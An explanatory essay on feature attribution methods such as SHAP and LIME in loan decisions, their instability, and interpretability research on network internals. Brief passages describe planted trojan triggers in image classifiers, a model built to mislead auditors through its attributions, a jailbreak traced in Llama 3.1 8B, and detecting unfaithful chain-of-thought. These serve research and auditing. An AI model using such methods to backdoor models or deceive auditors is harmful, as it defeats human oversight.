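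On the diabetes data, two runs with conditional averaging had the same top three features 83.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for ordinary SHAP.

This experiment used versions of SHAP that estimate the scores by sampling. Many lenders use tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP computes exact scores. If the lender also saves one background file and always uses it, the same application will always produce the same list. But someone still has to choose the file, and Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment on simulated refusals showed how much that choice can matter.

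Hwang and colleagues recommend that SHAP users report the results of several runs instead of treating one run as the explanation. A lender could do most of what is needed by recording the baseline and the reason for choosing it, the SHAP version, the number of runs, and how often each factor appeared in the top four. If a factor is in the top four in only half the runs, the lender should not present it to the applicant as a principal reason without further checks.

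### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

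Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to be in the same position. Suppose one method lists income, late payments and debt, and another lists late payments, income and age of oldest account. Their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 0.

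The team compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. On a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on German loan applications, perhaps because these have twenty features and the defendants' records have seven. They disagreed most on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

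Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change from where the applicant is now, while SHAP explains the difference from a baseline that may be far away. Income can account for much of that difference even if another £100 would barely change the model's output. This becomes a problem when someone who needs one answer doesn't know which of these questions they are asking.

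In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When people thought the explanations disagreed and SHAP was one of the options, they chose it 66.7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, rather than the case in front of them, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better.

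The paper's finding that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or not at all is based on the 14 people in the study who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and two tried to measure which explanation matched the model better. The sample is tiny, but the answers are believable because the software gives no guidance on which method suits a user's question.

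### What should the applicant change?

A negative attribution for income does not mean that a higher income would help, though an applicant who learns that their income has an attribution of −0.12 will probably conclude that it would. For example, suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant on £30,000 a score of 0.58 and average 0.80 over past applicants. Income then gets an attribution of −0.22 in both models. But if the first model gives 0.65 at £35,000 and the second gives 0.52, earning £5,000 more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

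*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is very general. Its main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the full gap from the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, the method Google Cloud offered for neural networks.

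The theorem also has two conditions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline includes some values outside that range.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough. Whatever a model does inside the range, the family must include models that do the same there and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this, but linear models do not.

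Now suppose that someone wants to decide between two claims about the model, for example that raising income slightly would increase the score or that it would decrease it. They see only the attributions and apply some rule to them. Specificity is the probability that they accept the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they accept the second when that is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the claim. The theorem says that for every possible rule,

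specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

"No better than random guessing" here means that a person can reach this limit while ignoring the attributions. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always accepting the first claim gives 1 and 0.

The proof extends the example of the two income models. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They can therefore construct two models with identical attributions for income, one whose score rises with income near the applicant and one whose score falls. A rule that uses only the attributions gives the same answer for both models.

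The theorem covers any question about how the model behaves when a feature changes near its present value, including which way to move the feature and whether moving it matters at all. It is a worst-case result about someone who knows nothing else about the model. It does not show that SHAP divides the gap incorrectly, or that every practical inference from SHAP is no better than chance. If a lender told an applicant that its model was built so that more income could never lower the score, the applicant would know which way to change their income, but that knowledge would come from the lender, not SHAP.

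The theorem does not strictly apply to tree ensembles either, since their outputs change in steps rather than in straight lines. But lenders who use them still face the same problem, because two step-shaped models of income can differ in the same way.

### From the worst case to trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues addressed the objection that lenders do not use models designed to make SHAP fail. They examined a family of one-feature curves too simple for their main theorem to apply. With a suitable baseline, the attribution had the opposite sign from the curve's slope for between a quarter and a half of the family.

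They also trained neural networks on five tables of data, including one of credit applications, and on three collections of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output, which gave them true answers to compare with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for finding features to which the network was unusually sensitive.

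LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though no method worked well on images. This makes some sense, since the question is about how the model behaves near the applicant, which is what LIME and gradients describe. Practitioners who preferred SHAP to LIME for its consistency may, if they were advising applicants, have chosen scores that are more consistent but answer a different question from the applicant's.

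Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then testing it directly by running the model. To find out whether another £5,000 of income would help, the bank can add £5,000 to the income on the application and run the model again. This gives the exact answer for that change, with everything else held constant. Checking many features at once takes more runs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, at least 90% of the time, whether a small change to ten features can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than a fixed rate. For a credit model that runs in a fraction of a second, this takes little computing time.

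This is close to searching for a counterfactual explanation, but with either method the bank still doesn't know which changes are realistic for the applicant.

Another reply is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions that involve one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the loan example, late payments and heavy debt could share one score. A joint score would represent an interaction more accurately, but the applicant could not tell from it which of the two to tackle first.

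### Finding a bad feature and clearing a model

Engineers who check a model for bad features can rely on SHAP more than applicants can, because it can show that a model uses a feature. If SHAP fills the gaps with values from background records and calculates the scores exactly, a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. A non-zero score for a postcode, even for one applicant, therefore shows that the model uses the postcode. This inference fails with conditional averaging, which can give credit to unused features.

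A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature. Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature model approves an existing customer who has a clean record and a guarantor. Being an existing customer scores exactly 0 for this person, even though the model uses that feature to decide which rule to apply to each applicant. Knowing that this person is a customer raises the average output when combined with some sets of the other features and lowers it with others, and the effects cancel.

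Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility for cancer trials in which the researchers made this mistake. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measure of patient survival. They could have checked this by removing the rule and recalculating the measure.

Nobody knows for certain which features a real neural network uses, so nobody can check explanations of it against a correct answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by altering the training data so that they knew which features the model had to use. Co-author Marco Tulio Ribeiro had also helped to create LIME.

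Researchers took photographs of two similar species of bird and relabelled them at random, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label. Then they altered every photograph that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A network that scored over 95% on new photographs had to be using the alteration. About 70 of the 100 networks they trained reached that level. A correct explanation of those networks would put nearly all of its attribution in the part of the picture where the alteration could appear.

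None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in the right area on average. But that area covered 40% of the picture on average, so a method that spread its attribution evenly would have scored 40%. The results also depended heavily on the type of alteration. The methods found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the network was relying on its absence. SHAP was also better at finding watermarks in large type, which people can see without help, than those in small type.

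Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They again assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest, so the articles were the only clue to the label. Some people treat a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, as a form of attribution. The network put 8.6% of its attention on the articles, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text. A different design, in which one part of the network selects words and another part receives only those, selected the articles almost perfectly. It did less well in a harder version where some articles carried no information, because it sometimes selected those too.

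These tests used pictures and text, so they do not show that SHAP would miss a bad column in a table of loan applications. LIME also did well in its creators' test on text. The best response to Zhou and colleagues' results is a check they suggest themselves. Before using an attribution method on the real model, an engineer can train a model that is certain to depend on a known feature and see whether the method finds it. A lender worried that its model relies on postcodes could do this in a day.

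Rehearsal helps with accidental faults. Someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead an auditor, so an auditor should not clear a model on its attributions alone.

### Do the scores help people decide?

Even a correct score is useful only if it helps people do something better. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with 796 people recruited online, some of whom were given placebo explanations.

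People chose between two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles model had looked more accurate during development but did worse on the New York listings used for the final test. In each of ten rounds, people saw bar charts of both models' most important features and chose the model they thought would work better in reality.

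One group saw SHAP scores. Two others saw the weights of simple linear models fitted by ridge and lasso regression. The placebo group saw random numbers in the same kind of chart. In the "sparse" version of the task, the models had eight extra features, most of them category indicators that are zero for most listings.

| Chart | Correct, original features | Correct, sparse version |
|---|---|---|
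| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the original features, SHAP was only about three percentage points better than random numbers. In the sparse version it was nine points better (69.5% against 60.2%), a worthwhile gain. People shown random charts still did surprisingly well in that version. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who learned nothing from the charts chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten sparse rounds. Without the placebo group, a reader might have credited SHAP with the whole difference between 69.5% and 50%.

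In the sparse version, people made worse choices with ridge weights than with random numbers, even though the weights accurately described a simple model. So an accurate explanation can do harm, perhaps by drawing attention away from a more useful clue. The number of features on the chart made no clear difference.

The participants in this experiment were mostly novices choosing between models, so the results provide little evidence about a loan officer deciding a case. The results are fairly consistent with those of LIME's newsgroup experiment. Both experiments suggest that scores can help people compare models if the flaw is visible in the features shown. Dinu and colleagues show that this benefit can almost disappear when the data change.

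Experts can misuse explanation tools too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists used the SHAP software and a tool that displays generalised additive models, which are readable models that add up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

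This counts against Rudin's position as well as the case for SHAP. People also misread the additive models' charts, even though the models were readable and the charts showed what they actually computed. A bank that replaced SHAP with a readable model would still have to train its staff, but it could at least correct a misreading by pointing to the model itself. With SHAP, the staff also have to understand the baseline and the sampling.

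The tools may still be useful despite what Kaur and colleagues found. Engineers can test what a score suggests, but loan officers and applicants usually can't, so they depend much more on the explanation being right.

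## Which questions about the inside of the model went unasked?

SHAP and LIME, in their general form, run a model on altered inputs and record its outputs. Two models that give the same outputs on those inputs get the same scores, even if their internal computations differ. So the scores don't show how a model gets from its inputs to its output, or how it would treat inputs unlike any in the data, and they can miss serious faults in how it handles such inputs. In one experiment with 200 people, heatmaps did not lead participants to reject a faulty network, even when the researchers had warned them what kind of fault to expect. Some researchers were studying the inside of networks during these years. By 2025 a team at Anthropic could trace part of a language model's computation, but it got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

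### Two models with the same scores

Suppose the bank's model, f, has an input z for a promotional code, and z is 0 for almost everyone. Another model, g, gives the same output as f unless z is 1. In that case g outputs 1, and the bank approves the loan whatever else is in the application. The applicant who scored 0.58 has z = 0, and so does every record in the background data.

For each set of features S, SHAP averages g's output over n hybrid records, which take the features in S from the applicant and the rest from a background record:

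v_g(S) = (1/n) · Σ g(x_S, b_rest)

Every hybrid takes its value of z from either the applicant or a background record, so z is always 0 and g gives the same output as f. That makes v_g(S) equal to v_f(S) for every set S. Adding z to a set does not change the set's value, so z scores 0, and every other feature has the same score under both models. LIME cannot distinguish the models either if it draws its altered values from the same data.

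The scores correctly explain this refusal, because the code had no effect on it. But they mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

A few records with the code would not help much. If one record in 1,000 has it, a random sample of 100 background records will contain none about 90% of the time. If the sample does contain one, only that record's output can differ between the models, and by at most 1, so z's score can't exceed 0.01 in size. An auditor would take that for noise next to −0.12 for income.

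SHAP would expose the code immediately if the auditor used it to explain a prediction for someone who had the code. Suppose the same applicant has z = 1 and the other features' effects simply add up. Averaged over all the orders in which features can be added, the output has fallen halfway from 0.80 to 0.58 when z is added, so z raises it from 0.69 to 1 and gets a score of 0.31. But the auditor would have to think of trying z = 1, and would then hardly need SHAP to find the code.

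A developer would probably have to build g on purpose, but a neural network can acquire a milder version by accident. If an input is 0 in every training record, ordinary training never adjusts the weights attached to it, so they keep their random starting values, and nobody knows how the network will respond the first time that input is 1.

TreeSHAP is a partial exception because it uses the trees' internal structure as well as their outputs. The 2018 version relies on record counts stored in the trees, so it can produce different scores for two ensembles with identical outputs. But the difference doesn't help the reader understand how either ensemble works.

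Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns models that have the same attribution scores but behave differently near the applicant. Models f and g behave identically near the applicant but differ somewhere outside the data. In a third case, two models agree on every possible input but compute the answer differently, so no amount of querying can tell them apart.

### What a bank might want to know about the inside

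For the loan model, the omitted questions would be something like these:

- **Which intermediate quantities does the model form?** One of them might track recent job loss.
- **By what steps does it reach the output?** The job-loss quantity might lower the score directly, or it might switch off the credit the model normally gives for a long-standing account.
- **Does one mechanism serve many inputs?** If the same quantity is behind thousands of refusals, one mistake in it affects all of them.
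- **What does the model represent without expressing it?** A network could form an accurate guess at an applicant's ethnicity from shopping records and make no use of it in today's decisions. After retraining, it might.
- **What would it do in conditions it has not met?** The bank would like to know this before a recession.

Users of MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, could get answers to several of these questions by typing WHY or HOW. A scorecard has no steps between the points and the total, so a lender whose idea of explanation came from scorecards had no reason to notice what attribution scores left out.

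### Heatmaps that ignored the network

Some explanation methods revealed less about a neural network than SHAP does, even though they work with its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such methods at Google by randomizing the networks' weights and checking whether the explanations changed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers until no learned weights remained. At each stage, the paper compared new heatmaps with the originals.

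The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network's weights were randomized in stages. Guided Backprop, which passes gradients back through the network and discards the negative ones, produced maps that barely changed at any stage, as did a combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. An engineer using either of the last two methods to debug the trained network would have got much the same picture from a network with random weights.

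Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But people look at the picture, and it still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized. This is because integrated gradients multiplies a sensitivity by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero whatever the network's weights are, so the shape of a bright object stays visible.

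In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and trained networks to memorise them. The networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still marked most of the strokes of a 0 as evidence in favour. The maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A person who expects an animal's outline to matter will find such a map convincing.

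The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP. Kernel SHAP should pass the test easily, because it uses only the model's outputs, and a network with random weights gives different outputs. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that a version of SHAP for neural networks responds to random weights, as did every method tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. Researchers still use the test as a routine check on new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

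Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The 2018 paper's more useful idea is that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't alter the explanation. A method is wrong for any task that depends on detecting one of those changes. Guided Backprop's maps stay the same when someone destroys the network, which rules it out for debugging. SHAP's scores stay the same under any change that doesn't affect outputs on the hybrid records, so they can explain one refusal but can't help find the promotional code.

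### Faults that nobody was looking for

LIME's famous success was showing people that a classifier relied on the snow in photographs to recognise wolves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder case, in which an engineer receives a faulty model and doesn't know what the fault is. Their example is a network meant to detect knee arthritis that relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

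They built such networks deliberately, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, one class was marked with a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the marker to new images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. Then they compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and over 0.75 is high.

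When the engineer knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the heatmaps did reasonably well. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a correct explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. None of the methods handled the blurred background reliably.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues gave a normal network a dog photograph with a tag, which the network ignored. Its heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to an explanation that attributed the prediction to the tag, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty network. An engineer could not have told from these heatmaps which network had the fault.

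To imitate an unknown fault, they compared the two networks on clean images, which is the comparison between f and g in practice. They concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal the fault, but their numbers are less decisive. The two networks' maps did differ for three of the four methods, with similarity between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or close to it on the scale they used. This difference probably would not help anyone, because an engineer normally has no second network to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

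The better evidence is their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had a warning about possible misleading signs in the data and others did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
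|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation made people more doubtful about the faulty model, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but none persuaded them to reject it. With a warning, only people who had the concept scores rejected it. The training images seem to have made people lukewarm about every model, including the one that worked.

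Concept scores, which come from inside the network, also missed an unknown fault, so the failure was not limited to feature attribution. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly counters this finding. It proposed another way to measure whether an explanation method can reveal an unknown fault, and according to its subtitle, some methods "may be effective". The heatmap methods in the 2022 experiments did not include LIME or SHAP, so the results apply to those two only by analogy.

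Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did include them. They planted 12 faults, or trojans, in an image classifier by tampering with a small fraction of its training data. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Redrawing a photograph in the texture of elephant skin made the network label it "ice cream" every time. A real fork in a photograph made the network label it "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

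They gave 16 attribution methods an easy version of the problem, with photographs that already contained the stickers, and measured how well each map matched the sticker's position. The baseline was an edge detector. Only occlusion, one of the oldest methods, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers part of the image and records how the output changes. LIME and one version of Shapley values did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but Kernel SHAP did not. The measure is a little unfair, because a map that lit up half the sticker and nothing else would be quite useful to a person but would not match perfectly. It is still a poor result for methods meant to show which part of the image mattered.

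In practice the engineer would not have photographs with the sticker in them. Casper and colleagues point out that a method which explains a model's behaviour on a dataset can only reveal features the dataset contains. They therefore also tested nine methods that construct images from scratch to push the network towards a chosen answer. A thousand people tried to identify the planted triggers from these images, choosing from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best methods, but no single method led them to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the faults involving texture.

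One of the nine methods used a network's internals to find faults nobody had planted. It makes artificial patches that fool the network, records the activity they cause in one of its late layers, and searches about 265,000 patches of real photographs for ones that cause similar activity. In one network, it found that adding a picture of a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton. But in the same paper, images built to excite individual neurons inside the network helped people less than images built to excite the output, probably because the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together.

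### Concepts and hidden layers

Researchers were working on the inside of networks at the very time that SHAP was spreading. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected that a photograph's pixels are the wrong units for an explanation. People think in terms of stripes or wheels. Their method, TCAV, measures whether a concept like "striped" matters to a class like "zebra":

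1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and some random pictures.
2. The software runs the network on all of them and records the activity in one hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output.
3. It fits a straight boundary between the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to the boundary, v, stands for "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph, it calculates how the network's zebra output h would change if the hidden activity a moved slightly in that direction, ∇h(a) · v.

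The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which the answer is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from one half.

In two widely used image networks, TCAV found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Pictures of women mattered for "apron", although no one had given the networks gender labels. Another network, which graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, often graded level 1 cases as level 2. TCAV showed that this network's level 1 output responded to a sign more typical of level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. Because the TCAV score covers a whole class of images, it also gives some idea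 of whether one mechanism serves many inputs.

Kim and colleagues compared this with heatmaps in a test where they knew the answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained networks on them, and measured how much each network relied on the captions by removing them. Fifty people then studied heatmaps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

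An obvious weakness of TCAV is that someone has to propose the concept. If nobody thinks of hospital tags, nobody collects pictures of them, which is how the method missed the unknown faults in the 2022 experiments.

Chris Olah and colleagues started instead from what the network had learned. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), they observed that much recent work dealt only with a network's input and output layers, and suggested the reason was that those layers have a clear meaning. A pixel represents a colour and an output represents a label, but a hidden neuron gives only a number. Named columns gave SHAP the same advantage in banking.

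"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gave hidden neurons a meaning by generating, for each one, a picture that excites it strongly. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some of these pictures looked like floppy ears or dog snouts. The paper then applied attribution to the neurons, scoring each one by its activity multiplied by the rate at which the output rises with that activity. The reader learned that a floppy-ear detector mattered to the answer "Labrador retriever", rather than that certain pixels did, and could trace that detector back to simpler ones in earlier layers.

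"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledged several difficulties. It used GoogLeNet because the network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but there were far too many to show, and grouping them lost information. It also used a simple attribution method, since no method seemed clearly right.

Researchers who looked inside networks still used attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Bridges, Not Walls* that separate research communities developed scores for input features, training records and internal components from the same few techniques, such as taking gradients or removing something and observing the effect. On this view, the field narrowed its choice of what to score. Someone who can calculate the effect of income on a prediction already knows most of how to calculate the effect of a neuron, but working out what the neuron stands for is harder.

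### Attribution graphs

In large language models, a single neuron usually has many unrelated roles, so pictures and labels for neurons explain little. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way around this in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for part of the model, in which only a small number of components are active at a time. Many of these components respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The researchers call the components features, but this report calls them "internal features" to distinguish them from inputs like income.

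For one prompt, the software draws a graph with the words of the prompt at one end, the model's next word at the other, and the active internal features in between. An arrow from internal feature s to internal feature t has the score

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. The scores on all the arrows into t add up to t's total input. This is the additive rule of feature attribution again, applied at every step instead of once between the input and the output. There is even a hidden baseline, since each score compares the internal feature's actual activity with none.

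*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". Scores for the words of the prompt would probably rank "Dallas" and "capital" highest whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the whole answer.

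The graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, along with a shortcut that skipped Texas. To check this, the researchers suppressed the activity for Texas in the original model and added the activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real. No experiment on the words alone could have provided it, because changing Dallas to Oakland changes the answer whether or not the model identifies the state first.

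A model can also represent things that never appear in its output. In one experiment, a model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The line ended in "rabbit", and "habit" never appeared. When the researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green", the likely ending changed. They found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

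The method has considerable limits. The substitute built for a smaller test model picked the same next word as that model only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy ones. The researchers therefore add correction terms for each prompt to make the two match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms, and matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so it does not explain why the model uses those words. Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, published the successes, and describe the graphs as hypotheses.

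By late 2026 other groups had extended the method, helped by the free software that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* in May 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the labelling of internal features, which people had previously done by inspecting examples, and found a group of features behind a trick that gets harmful advice out of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the graphs to an image generator and checked their predictions by switching off internal features in the original model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) used them to detect written reasoning that did not match a model's internal computation. It is still unclear whether the shape of a graph can warn of a failure. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that correct answers have deeper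 and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the evidence. But in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 57 failures by language models, the failures did not fall into clear types by structure.

### Does a bank need any of this?

Much of what people ask about loans can probably be answered without looking inside the model. A refused applicant wants to know what counted against them and what would change the decision, and both questions are about inputs and outputs. If two models would give the same answer to every possible application, the applicant has no reason to care which one the bank uses. The law on adverse action notices does not require lenders to go beyond inputs and outputs either.

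The promotional code is a weak reason to open up the model when the data is a small table. SHAP misses the code because it takes its values from the data, but the bank can set z to 1 itself and run the model. It can also search for faults that need several columns at once. With 23 columns, each cut into ten ranges, there are about 1.8 million ways to set three of them, and a model that takes a millisecond per application could run them all in half an hour. If the model is a scorecard or a set of short rules, someone can read it.

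This defence weakens as the inputs grow. Each photograph in Casper and colleagues' experiments contains about 150,000 colour values, and a single sticker covers more than 12,000 of them. Nobody can try every possible sticker, let alone every prompt someone might type into a chatbot, so it would help to find out from a model's internals what it responds to. The case for studying internals is therefore strongest for models with large inputs, which banks were not using when explainability came to mean attribution scores.

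It also matters whether the internal methods are right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the things they describe, and the model must have been trained for that kind of intervention. Ordinary SHAP can break the second condition when it generates a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. Internal methods can break it too. When researchers replace Texas with California inside a network, they may put it into a state that no prompt would produce, so its response may not show how it normally works.

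Some of the checks on attribution graphs are also weaker than they sound. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the procedure holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, so agreement in that part is automatic. They put most weight on changes in the model's answer. That seems right, and it means that even researchers who study a model's internals get their best evidence from its outputs.

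Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt the usefulness of both kinds of explanation. They complain that methods "from feature attributions to sparse autoencoders" rarely affect how people work, and that researchers can display a model's internal representations without helping anyone decide what to do. They exempt research whose purpose is scientific understanding. In their survey, 15 of the 34 people who had used explanation methods said that one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. A loan officer given an attribution graph would have the same difficulty and would need to check several hundred nodes.
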